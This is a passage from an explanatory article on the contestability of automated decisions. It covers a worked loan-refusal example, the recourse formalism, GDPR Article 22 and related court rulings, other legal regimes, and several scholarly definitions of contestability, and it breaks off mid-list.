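# Contestability in explainable AI and its missing formal definition

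## Explaining, justifying, changing and challenging an automated decision

Contestability is the ability of a person affected by an automated decision, such as one about a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment, to challenge it with some prospect of review or change. Some laws require organisations to allow such challenges. For example, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation includes a right to contest certain decisions. Researchers who build tools for explaining AI systems also often name contestability as a purpose of their work. There is much less agreement on what the word means, and attempts to define it mathematically are recent.

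### A refused loan

In an invented example, a lender uses a statistical model to estimate how likely each applicant is to repay, and approves those whose estimate exceeds 0.70. Ana's estimate is 0.66, so the lender refuses her. Her file wrongly lists her income as 24,000 instead of 42,000. With the correct income, the model gives 0.78, which is enough for the loan. The file also shows a career break, which Ana took for parental leave, and the break counted against her.

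The lender cannot know in advance whether Ana will repay, so it uses a model to estimate how likely she is to do so. The model is a rule, learned from the records of past borrowers, that turns a list of features into an estimate between 0 and 1. Features are recorded facts about her, such as income, employment status, existing debt and credit history. The lender approves the loan when p(x) > τ and refuses it otherwise, where x is the features on file, p(x) is the estimate and τ is the threshold. For Ana, p(x) is 0.66 and τ is 0.70.

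The lender chose that threshold. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, treat this choice as ethical because it sets how much risk of error the lender accepts. At any threshold, some approved applicants will default and some refused ones would have repaid. If the lender had set it at 0.65, Ana would have got her loan even with the wrong income.

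Some models are simple enough for a person to read, such as a short weighted sum that shows the weight of each feature. Others, such as large neural networks, have so many parameters that nobody can follow how the inputs combined to produce the output. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to give people an understandable account of such systems. The US defence research agency DARPA introduced the term in 2016 (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026, *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*). An explanation can be global, covering the model's behaviour across all applicants, or local, covering a single output.

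One form of local explanation divides the estimate among the features. Tajouri and colleagues give the example of an applicant with a low income, a stable job and two recent defaults. The average risk of default is 0.4. Her income adds 0.2, the defaults add 0.3 and the job subtracts 0.1, so her estimated risk is 0.8 and she is refused. (A higher number is worse here, unlike in Ana's case.) Another form, the counterfactual explanation, describes a small change in the inputs that would have changed the output. For example, it might give the income at which the lender would have approved the loan.

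### Reasons for the outcome and reasons that defend it

Ana might first ask for an explanation, an account of how or why the system reached its output. The lender could reply that her estimate was 0.66, below the required 0.70, and that an income of 24,000 and a gap in employment lowered it most. She would probably discover the mistake about her income from this reply, but she would not learn whether the lender should have counted the gap.

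For that she needs a justification, meaning reasons that show a decision, or the use of a system, is acceptable under some norm. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with another loan refusal, in which the applicant's age was a factor. Telling the applicant this helps explain the refusal but does not justify it, because under anti-discrimination law the mere fact that age counted is not a valid defence. The lender would have to show how the refusal follows from its policy, for instance a rule that borrowers must be of legal age and that a loan must end before the borrower retires.

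Ana's career break raises the same issue. Suppose that, in the lender's records, people with gaps in employment repaid a little less often. That would explain why a model trained on those records gives Ana a lower estimate. But an explanation of how the model works, however detailed, can't settle whether a lender may hold parental leave against an applicant.

A good justification does not necessarily change the decision. Tajouri and colleagues use an imagined exchange in which a lender refuses a loan to an applicant because her debt-to-income ratio exceeds 45%, the limit in its credit policy, which is based on national consumer-credit rules. She objects that she has just found a permanent job. The lender answers that the limit exists to keep people from taking on too much debt and that it must apply the same standard to everyone. This answer appeals to a norm that she can examine and dispute,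 whereas a list of feature weights does not.

Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that XAI has mostly supplied descriptive information, while people affected by decisions also ask why an outcome is right. They reason that people see an institution's intentions behind its software and judge the software by those intentions. This position paper draws on earlier psychology and design research and reports no new experiment, so it is better evidence for the distinction than for how much people want each kind of answer.

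Authors also differ over what a justification is supposed to defend. For Tajouri and colleagues, it is a decision that its recipient can accept. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, reserve the word for the defence of using a model at all, across everyone it might affect. They argue that developers and decision makers must show that the model is reliable, because ordinary applicants cannot run the necessary tests. The word can reasonably cover both meanings, provided they are kept distinct. The lender could prove that its model predicts repayment well over thousands of applicants, and equally well for men and women, even though it refused Ana on the basis of an income that isn't hers.

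### Recourse

Ana might instead accept the refusal and ask what would get her the loan next time. She would then be asking for recourse, which is advice on what a person can change to get a better decision, assuming the present one is correct. In *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) start with a software engineer whose bank refuses her a mortgage. She wants to know why the bank refused and what she can do to get a mortgage in the future. They find several overlapping verbal definitions of recourse in the literature, and group more than fifty technical papers under one kind of problem, constrained optimisation over a fixed model.

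Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, had already given that problem a compact form. Write f(x) for the decision on a person with features x, with +1 for approval and −1 for refusal. Let a be an action, meaning a list of changes to the features. The task is then to

minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x).

Here A(x) is the set of changes open to this person, and the cost rises with the size of the change. The aim is to find the least burdensome combination of changes she could feasibly make that would turn the refusal into an approval. For a feature that nobody can alter, the only permitted change is zero. Other features can change in only one direction; for example, a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one.

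Ustun and colleagues call a list of such solutions a flipset. In their hypothetical example, a person refused credit could reverse the decision by going from five credit cards to three, reducing current debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or opening both a savings account and a retirement account. Sometimes the problem has no solution, which proves that nothing within the person's power will change the outcome as long as the lender keeps the model. This can happen even with a simple, transparent model, because it may depend on features that people cannot change. A lender may also close off a route to approval by raising its threshold. A flipset does not explain the decision, because the easiest way to reverse a decision need not correspond to the main reasons for it.

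*The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, 2020) makes the philosophical case for recourse. People plan in chains: a loan pays for a car, the car makes a well-paid job possible, and the job supports a family. One refusal can ruin the whole plan, and someone who sees no way of reversing such refusals has little reason to plan. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano nonetheless find several problems with the formula. They doubt that algorithm designers alone should decide what goes into A(x). Ustun and colleagues treat debt and the lack of a savings account as things a person can change, yet a graduate with a large, high-interest student loan may never pay it down, and an undocumented immigrant may be unable to open an account. The lender may also change its model while the applicant is following the advice.

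The more recent *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) refines the formula. It starts from a version that seeks the least demanding action with a high enough probability of success, and shows by example that side effects matter. Suppose a lender grants a loan if income exceeds spending by at least 1 unit, and an applicant's margin is 0.5. An extra 0.5 of income looks sufficient, but if she spends a fraction α of every additional unit she earns, she needs 0.5/(1 − α). That is double the original figure when α is one half, and once α reaches 1 no raise is large enough. The paper's main revision concerns the second application, which is a new event under changed conditions. For example, a student who resits a failed exam two weeks later has much the same ability, but may have slept better or worse.

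*Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) brings 27 recourse methods into a common test framework. The methods have different and sometimes conflicting aims, such as keeping changes small, keeping them few, or giving advice that still holds after the model is updated. But they all recognisably address the same problem, and in that sense the formal definition of recourse is settled.

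### Contesting, and why the recourse formula does not fit it

Ana already earns 42,000, so she doesn't need to earn more. She wants the lender to review what it did. This is a contestation, an actual challenge to a decision, the reasoning behind it or the system that made it.

Huang and Grote distinguish contesting from recourse by time and attitude. Recourse concerns a future decision, whereas contesting tries to change a past one. The distinction depends on which decision the person hopes to change, not on where the information comes from, so an applicant could contest an old refusal by pointing to a policy change that the lender has already approved. Recourse also assumes cooperation, in that the applicant accepts the refusal as unproblematic and trusts the advice to reflect how the model works. Contesting is adversarial. The applicant suspects that something went wrong, and the lender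 may prefer that she not find out what, because an error could damage trust in the lender or expose it to liability.

Freiesleben and colleagues describe the same contrast by what changes. After successful recourse, the applicant gets the loan and has also become someone who will repay it, whereas successful contestation changes only the decision, so that it matches what was already true of her. This account fits Ana's complaint about her income well. It fits her complaint about parental leave less well, because she can object to the lender counting the leave at all without claiming that the estimate is inaccurate. Dignum and colleagues' scheme covers both complaints, since it allows a person to challenge the input data, the algorithm (including its fairness and its fit with policy) or the output.

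Authors use different vocabulary. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano use "recourse" broadly, for any systematic way of reversing unfavourable decisions. They then distinguish recourse "narrowly conceived", where the data are correct, from appeal, where the data are faulty or incomplete. Ana's wrong income is a clear case for appeal, but her career break is not, because it is recorded accurately in her file. They suggest that a refusal letter should offer both routes. It would describe the profile that would have succeeded and give applicants an office to contact for an appeal if they think they already fit it, or a date by which to make the changes and try again if they don't. If Ana's letter included the lowest income that would have been enough, the figure would be no higher than what she already earns.

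The formal definition of recourse cannot be reused for contestability, as Ana's file shows. Adding 18,000 to her income entry gives f(x + a) = +1, whether Ana finds a job that pays 18,000 more or a clerk corrects a typing error. As Venkatasubramanian and Alfano note, the difference between the two lies outside the mathematical model. The formula takes the features x as true and the rule f as given, but these are what a person disputes when contesting a decision.

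The set A(x) also makes recourse unsuitable for contesting a decision, because it excludes whatever a person cannot change. Ana cannot undo a past career break, so a recourse method would not show her what the decision would have been without it. Huang and Grote observe that the features useful for contesting tend not to overlap with those useful for recourse, because the inadmissible features are often traits such as race, gender or age. Minimising cost is also irrelevant to contesting. An applicant who would have succeeded had she been white has grounds for complaint, even if an extra year of experience would have been the smaller change.

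Anyone with access to the model can check whether a change to the input succeeds by testing whether f(x + a) = +1. Whether Ana's challenge should succeed depends on factors that do not appear in the formula: a payslip, the law or the lender's policy on parental leave, and how much proof a reviewer should demand.

Researchers have proposed several formal definitions of contestability but have not agreed on one. Some definitions are based on error in the decision, some on the exchange of arguments, and some on scores for a system's properties.

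## What the law requires and what it leaves undefined

Legislators gave people a right to contest automated decisions before researchers tried to define contestability formally. The best-known version is in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. As Rijo recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), a French law of 1978 barred courts from basing a judgment about someone's behaviour solely on automated processing, and an EU directive of 1995 generalised the idea. The directive's only example of a safeguard was a chance for the person to give their point of view. The GDPR added human intervention and a right to contest the decision, but it does not define "contest".

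### When Article 22 applies

Article 22(1) covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. Recital 71 gives two examples of similarly significant effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruiting without any human intervention. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they do not create rights on their own.) The refusal Ana received matches the credit example if the lender's software issued it without human involvement.

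Under guidelines the Article 29 Working Party adopted in 2017, a lender cannot escape Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" on every refusal. The Working Party, which brought together the EU's data protection authorities until the European Data Protection Board replaced it in 2018, held that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, offers practical tests from a consultant's point of view. For example, the reviewer should see why the system flagged this particular person, have time to disagree, and depart from the system's proposals often enough to show that disagreement is possible.

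Article 22(2) allows solely automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Article 22(4) sets stricter conditions for sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

The right to contest appears in Article 22(3), which covers only decisions that rely on contract or consent. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own, but Article 22 does not list them. If a system authorised by such a law stops someone's welfare payment, that person may have to rely on national administrative law to challenge the decision.

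The Working Party read Article 22(1) as a prohibition, although it is worded as a right, and the EU Court of Justice later agreed. An automated decision that fits none of the exceptions is therefore unlawful even if nobody complains. The right to contest in Article 22(3) applies to decisions that the organisation was allowed to automate, so it would be almost useless if people could only argue that the automation was illegal. They must be able to dispute at least some of the decision's content, though the GDPR does not specify how much.

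### The safeguards and the gaps

Under Article 22(3), the organisation must provide at least human intervention, a chance for the person to express their point of view, and a way to contest the decision. Ana could ask for an employee to look at her file, tell them it lists the wrong income, and ask for a different decision. The article lists contesting a decision separately from expressing a point of view, so contesting presumably involves more. Mendoza and Bygrave (2017), in *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, compare it to a right of appeal and argue that it would mean little unless the decision maker had to consider the challenge on its merits and give reasons.

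Recital 71 adds an explanation of the decision to the list of safeguards. *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) argues that the GDPR gives people no enforceable right to have individual decisions explained, because Article 22 leaves this safeguard out. The recital also calls on organisations to use appropriate statistical procedures, correct the causes of inaccuracy and prevent discriminatory effects. A person might complain that an organisation failed to do these things, but the recital does not connect them to the right to contest.

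No provision lists the grounds for contesting, meaning the facts or norms that a person may rely on. Ana's wrong income is an obvious ground, because Article 16 already entitles people to have inaccurate data corrected. It is much less clear whether she can contest the lender's choice of a 0.70 threshold, the use of accurate data such as her career break, or the weight that the model gave the break.

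The GDPR sets out little procedure. Article 12 makes requests free and gives the organisation one month to tell the person what action it has taken, with two further months for complex cases. The regulation sets no time limit for Ana to bring her challenge and doesn't guarantee her a hearing. No article prevents the manager who designed the lending process from reviewing her challenge.

Article 5(2) makes the organisation responsible for showing that it follows the GDPR's general principles, which include accuracy and fairness. But the GDPR does not specify how strong Ana's evidence must be before the lender has to reconsider the refusal (the review standard) or reverse it (the overturn standard).

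The GDPR is equally vague about redress, or what the lender must do if the challenge succeeds. Ana can complain to a data protection authority, go to court, or claim compensation if she has suffered damage. A lender that corrected her income and then ignored the correction would hardly be honouring her right, but the GDPR does not specify whether the lender must run the model again, have a person make a new decision, or look for the same fault in other applicants' files.

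### How legal scholars fill the gaps

One approach is to ask what people would need to know to contest a decision. Bayamlıoğlu's *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation* (2022) treats the right as a due process provision, which guarantees a fair procedure, and derives transparency duties from it. Bayamlıoğlu's earlier *Contesting Automated Decisions* (2018) lists the kinds of information involved: the data used in the decision, the norms embedded in the system, the decision's context and consequences, and who is accountable for it. Disclosing the algorithm alone would not provide all of this information.

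For Ana, the data would include the 24,000 figure, and the norms would include the treatment of career breaks and the 0.70 threshold. Presenting the decision this way would let her dispute the data and the norms separately. This is harder to do for a large neural network, which contains no written rule about career breaks. Someone would have to reconstruct the rule from the network's behaviour, and the reconstruction might be wrong.

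Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, examine how other laws organise challenges and classify contestation regimes along two dimensions. The first is whether a regime sets detailed rules for a challenge or only a general standard. The second is whether it focuses on procedure or also gives people substantive rights, which help determine who should win. Article 22 is a procedural standard. The organisation must allow challenges but has wide discretion over how to run and decide them.

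Their other examples cover the remaining combinations. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act sets detailed procedural rules. A website removes material after a copyright complaint, the person who posted it can send a counter-notice, and the website restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues. The EU's "right to be forgotten" gives people a substantive right to have some search results about them removed, but the search engine applies a general standard, weighing their privacy against the public's interest in the information.

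The US Fair Credit Billing Act sets detailed rules for disputing a credit card bill and gives customers substantive rights. It lists what counts as a billing error and gives the customer 60 days to report one. The card issuer must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles, up to a maximum of 90 days. The issuer may not try to collect the disputed amount while the dispute is open, and it must correct the account if there was an error.

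So legislators can specify contestation precisely, at least for a narrow class of disputes. Billing errors come in a few familiar kinds, and records usually show who is right. Ana's complaint about her income is similar, so a law could handle it in much the same way. Her complaint about parental leave is harder to reduce to a list of errors. For complaints like that, a general standard leaves room for objections the legislator did not foresee, but it also lets lenders fill in the details, at least until a regulator or court corrects them.

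### What the Court of Justice has added

Two rulings clarified who must answer a challenge and what information a person can get before making one. The first, case C-634/21 of 7 December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that sells scores estimating how likely people are to repay. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the company described its method only in general terms and withheld the rest as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

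The Court held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the bureau that calculated the score would fall outside Article 22 and the bank would have to account for the score without knowing how it was calculated.

The ruling made credit bureaus responsible, but it did not specify how a challenge should proceed when both a bureau and a bank are involved. The bureau can correct a score, but only the bank can grant the loan, and it may be unable to check the score. If a person successfully contests the score, it remains unclear whether the bank must reconsider its refusal.

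The second ruling, in case C-203/22 of 27 February 2025, dealt with explanations. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit standing as insufficient in an automated assessment. The customer relied on Article 15(1)(h), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision.

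The Court treated this as a right to an explanation, which largely settled the dispute that Wachter and colleagues had raised. The agency must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because most people could not understand them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to show how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result, which resembles a counterfactual explanation.

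An organisation also cannot refuse to answer simply by claiming a trade secret. It must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. An Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information, according to Rijo.

The Court reasoned that people need to understand the reasons for a decision to express their point of view and contest it effectively. In principle this gives explainable AI a legal test, but the test is incomplete unless it specifies what a person may contest. If Ana may dispute only facts, she needs to know which data the lender used and how they affected the result. If she may also dispute whether parental leave should count, she also needs a justification for counting it, which a description of the procedure need not include.

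### The Uber fine

Regulators have so far addressed the prohibition in Article 22 more than the right to contest. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. According to the summary in the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and made the deactivation permanent if the ratings stayed low.

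CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French data protection authority, explains that Article 22 applied because no human intervened in the decisions and drivers without an account could not work through Uber or earn money from it. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. According to the authority, Uber has since stopped the violations, but it has appealed the fine, and no court has given a final ruling.

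Even if the fine stands, it will give little guidance on the right to contest. The authority found breaches of the prohibition and the duty to inform, but not of the right to contest. Because it found no human involvement, it did not have to decide how thorough a review must be. According to Hennis, Uber maintains that people now take part in these decisions and that drivers can challenge a deactivation. The fine does not settle whether that process satisfies Article 22(3).

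The same authority began a consultation in April 2026 on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. Its draft covers the boundary between general and specific explanations and the limits that trade secrets place on disclosure. PPC Land, a trade news site, also reports a survey in which nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for human intervention.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

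Article 22 may soon change. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would simplify several EU digital laws (COM(2025) 837; European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. A lender could therefore rely on the contract exception without showing that it needed to automate the decision.

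The member states' governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, resisted part of the Commission's proposal. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, observed in March that the Council's draft appeared to have dropped the restructuring of Article 22 (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council's compromise text of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again worded the article as a right and repeated the three safeguards. Its recitals kept the Commission's point that a decision may be automated even when a human could make it. Neither the Commission's proposal nor the May draft defines "contest".

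A less noticeable change could matter more to people preparing a challenge. The Commission proposed letting organisations refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A lender might have argued that Ana wanted her file to get a loan, not to protect her data. The Council's May draft instead requires the organisation to demonstrate an abusive intention. Most people discover automated decisions through access requests, according to Rijo, so a broad power to refuse them would have weakened the right to contest even if Article 22 stayed the same.

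None of these changes is law yet. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks on a final text can start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). In mid-November, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) still described the package as a proposal. For now, the 2018 wording of Article 22 applies.

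### Other regimes

Other laws divide up explanation, review and redress in different ways.

| Regime | What an affected person can do | Deadlines and redress in the text | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Obtain human intervention, express a view and contest a solely automated decision that relies on contract or consent | Response within one month, or up to three for complex cases; no specific redress | In force; amendments under negotiation |
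| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Obtain an explanation of an automated credit assessment, express a view and request a review | No fixed deadline for the review; no specific redress | Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Obtain an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | None | Original start date 2 August 2026, but main duties for the systems concerned postponed to 2 December 2027 |
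| EU Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Obtain an explanation and request a review of decisions about platform work | Reply within two weeks; correction or compensation if the decision infringed the worker's rights | Deadline for national laws passed on 2 December 2026 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Receive information, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest | No specific redress | In force since 5 February 2026 |
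| Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act | Use rights to disclosure, correction and reconsideration | Implementing rules not final | Enacted; interim draft rules dated 6 October 2026 |
| OECD AI Principles | Receive information that makes it possible to challenge an output | None | Not binding |
| Australia's AI Ethics Principles | Use a "timely process" to challenge an AI system's use or outcomes | No fixed deadline | Voluntary |

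The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation but no right to contest the decision. Article 86 covers decisions that organisations make using certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it can apply when a human makes the final decision with the help of a system's output. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

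It is uncertain whether people can already use Article 86. The Council adopted amendments to the AI Act on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for obligations on high-risk systems in the category that includes credit scoring. Article 86 is in a separate chapter, which was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, so on its face the right already applies. But a lender could argue that the right has nothing to apply to until the rules on high-risk systems take effect.

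The Platform Work Directive goes furthest towards specifying a procedure. It covers people who work through apps such as Uber's and applies to decisions that an automated system takes or supports. When a platform suspends an account or withholds pay, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker requests a review, the platform must give a precise and substantiated reply within two weeks. A human must take any decision to suspend or close an account. Even the directive sets no standard of proof for a review, however, and redress depends on whether the decision infringed the worker's rights, which other laws define.

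In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles that weaken its prohibition. Organisations may now make significant automated decisions for a wider range of purposes, except where sensitive data is involved, provided they offer safeguards. The Act keeps the right to contest and applies it to significant automated decisions in general, but it still does not list the grounds for a challenge.

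Colorado's Department of Law is drafting rules to work out the details. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* describes a comment that Kerry Thornhill, a master's student at the University of North Texas, filed on the draft in October 2026. Thornhill argues that an applicant learns very little from hearing that an employer considered "employment information". If the employer instead says it found four months of relevant experience on record and required twelve, the applicant can question the record, the way the employer applied the requirement, or the inference it drew. Thornhill also proposes protecting people from avoidable harm during a review and keeping records of what the human reviewer considered. Colorado had not adopted these suggestions when Thornhill published the description.

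From 1 January 2027, California generally requires businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions to let people opt out of it. A business can avoid this duty by offering an appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision.

The non-binding principles are broader and vaguer than the binding laws. The OECD asks those who develop or use AI to provide information that lets people challenge an output. Australia's principle also covers challenges to the *use* of a system, and extends to effects on communities and the environment. For example, a neighbourhood could invoke it against a policing tool without pointing to a decision about any one resident. Few binding laws cover as much, but nobody can enforce the Australian principle in court.

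### What Ana can demand

Suppose Ana lives in the EU and the lender's software refused her without human involvement. She can ask for a copy of her data, which would show the income of 24,000. She can also ask how the lender used the data, and after the Dun & Bradstreet ruling the lender must give her an explanation she can understand. She can have her income corrected and ask for a review by someone with the power to change the decision. The lender must ordinarily respond within a month.

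The Consumer Credit Directive strengthens Ana's position because it applies whenever a credit assessment *involves* automated processing. If an employee had approved the refusal, the lender might dispute that Article 22 applied, but Ana could still request a review under the directive once her country had put it into national law.

She will probably get the income corrected, but she is less certain to get the loan. The corrected estimate of 0.78 is above the lender's own threshold, which gives her a strong argument, though none of these laws entitles her to a loan on that basis. They also do not establish whether one payslip is enough proof or whether the lender may ask for tax records first.

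Ana's best ground for contesting the use of her career break lies outside data protection law. An EU directive of 2004 on equal treatment in access to goods and services prohibits indirect sex discrimination, which can occur when a seemingly neutral practice puts women at a particular disadvantage. Counting career breaks might be indirect discrimination if women take more parental leave than men, unless the lender can show that the practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the directive requires the other side to prove that there was none. To establish such facts, Ana would probably need information about how the model affects many applicants, which her own file does not contain.

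The lender faces uncertainty too. It must let Ana contest the refusal, but it cannot look up which objections its reviewer has to consider or what evidence should be enough to reverse the decision. If the error came from a faulty form that also recorded other applicants' incomes wrongly, the GDPR's accuracy principle gives the lender a reason to correct their files, but Article 22 does not settle whether it must also reopen refusals that nobody has contested.

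## Definitions of contestability in words

Because the laws don't define "contest", researchers have written their own definitions. They had different people in mind, including therapists, lawyers, patients and city residents, so a lender could satisfy some definitions and fail others.

### Intervention built into the design

An early definition came from Hirsch and colleagues, who worked on a system that evaluates how psychotherapists deliver therapy. In 2017 they described contestability as "humans challenging machine predictions", according to *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023). They worried that managers might use the scores as a crude measure of a therapist's work. *Shaping Our Tools*, by Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan, reports that the group wanted therapists to be able to see what a score was based on, ask questions and record disagreement.

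This suits a therapist, who both uses the system and receives its judgements, but it suits Ana badly because she never sees the lender's software. A loan officer could trace her estimate and record an objection, but she could not.

*Human intervention in automated decision-making* (Almada, 2019) starts from the people whom decisions affect and their right to human intervention under the GDPR. Almada finds it unclear whether this right covers decisions in which a human played some part. Almada also warns that people may lack the information to use the right, and that the human who intervenes may introduce new biases.

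Almada proposes contestability by design, which makes the means of contesting decisions a requirement at every stage of a system's life. At a minimum, users and third parties must be able to "effectively seek human intervention" in a given decision (quoted in *Designing for Contestation*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021). Almada would also involve a representative sample of stakeholders in the design. At Ana's lender, parents might then have objected to the use of career breaks before anyone was refused a loan because of them.

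A lender could easily meet the minimum in form by having an employee read Ana's complaint about parental leave and confirm the refusal without answering it. This would count as human intervention, and the definition does not specify what would make the intervention effective. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues that contesting takes more than human intervention or generic opposition to an outcome. Sarra requires an exchange of arguments between the person and those in control of the system, so the lender would have to respond to what Ana said about her leave.

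### A process after the decision

Lyons and colleagues distinguish two tasks that the word "contestability" can conflate: building systems that experts can question and correct as they work, and giving decision subjects the means to appeal.

Their example of an appeal is a court case in Houston, where a school district had used a statistical measure of students' progress to evaluate teachers and end some of their contracts. The company behind the measure kept its method secret. Twelve teachers and their union successfully argued that this secrecy kept them from meaningfully challenging the terminations. They could have made their case without an interactive tool, but they needed information about the decisions.

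To work out what else an appeal needs, Lyons and colleagues turn to Australian administrative law, which provides several ways to have a government decision reviewed. In a merits review, the reviewer considers whether the decision was right given the facts, law and policy, and can make a new one. In a judicial review, a court considers only whether the process was lawful, and can order the original decision maker to decide again. A merits reviewer could look at Ana's payslip and approve her loan, while a reviewer limited to checking the process could find fault with the lender's procedure but would have to send the case back.

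The same three researchers then studied what other people meant by the word. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analyses responses to a 2019 Australian government discussion paper, which contained a draft of Australia's AI Ethics Principles. The draft would let people challenge the use or output of "the algorithm". Companies, universities, public bodies, community groups and individuals sent more than 130 written submissions, of which 116 were public. The lead author read all 116, searched them for terms such as "contest", "appeal" and "redress", and found 65 that used at least one. She then coded the relevant passages and grouped the codes into themes.

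Most submitters treated contestability as a process that follows a decision. They favoured existing routes for challenging human decisions, such as an internal review followed by an ombudsman, tribunal or court. Only a few, including the AI Now Institute, considered building the process into the system. Submitters disagreed about whether contestability matters for its own sake or as a means to fairness, accountability or autonomy. They broadly agreed that it protects individuals, and many wanted it to be legally enforceable.

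They left four matters for governments or decision makers to settle: what people may contest, who may contest it, who is accountable and what type of review to provide. Microsoft, for example, thought "the algorithm" was too narrow a target and preferred the whole AI system. The information commissioner's office in the state of Victoria would let people contest an algorithm that might affect them in the future, which is much broader than the usual idea of an appeal.

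The study is good evidence of how organisations that may have to run appeals understood contestability in 2019. It is weaker evidence of what affected people want, since most submissions came from academia and the private sector. Lyons and colleagues also suspect that some respondents proposed familiar processes because they could not imagine others.

Australia's "robo-debt" system shows where individual appeals fall short. Over four years, the government compared welfare payments with tax returns and automatically sent people demands for repayment. It pressed recipients to prove that they owed nothing, although the law required the government to prove the debt. People could appeal to a tribunal, which overturned some debts because of faults in the system as a whole, but the government kept using the system. It did not concede that the system was unlawful or agree to refund the payments until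 after a class action. Each debt was contestable in the sense used in most submissions, but many people never appealed, and other people's successful appeals did not protect them.

### A tool for professionals

Kluttz and colleagues define contestability as the ability to challenge machine predictions, and they focus on professionals who use a system to support their own judgement. They worry that these professionals will defer to the system, lose some of their skill and still take the blame when it fails. Their main case is predictive coding, software that helps lawyers search electronic documents during litigation.

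Kluttz and colleagues argue that explaining a system's output is not enough, because people must still challenge it through a separate channel such as an appeal. A contestable system would let a lawyer question and correct its predictions while working, and it would improve from those corrections. Google's What-If Tool, which lets users alter data and compare the results, gives an idea of how this might work. But Kluttz and colleagues call contestable design a research agenda and do not claim to have a settled set of techniques.

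There are legal reasons to want such systems. The US Congress excluded some clinical software from medical-device rules, provided that professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations.

Kluttz and colleagues want contestable systems to serve decision subjects too, but their definition works poorly when the professional and the decision subject disagree. Suppose a loan officer can query and override the lender's model, and believes that career breaks should count. The officer then has no reason to challenge Ana's estimate. Ana does have a reason, but she has no access to the tool.

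### Four kinds of information for patients

Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, ask what a hospital should tell a patient whose diagnosis involved AI. A full scientific account of why the diagnosis was the best available would demand a great deal, while a bare statement that a machine made it would be of little use. They propose to explain enough for the patient to contest the diagnosis effectively. That takes information about four things, which they break down into thirteen items:

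- The use of data: which types of personal data the system used, and where they came from.
- Possible bias: what data the developers trained the system on, who labelled the data, and which biases someone tested for.
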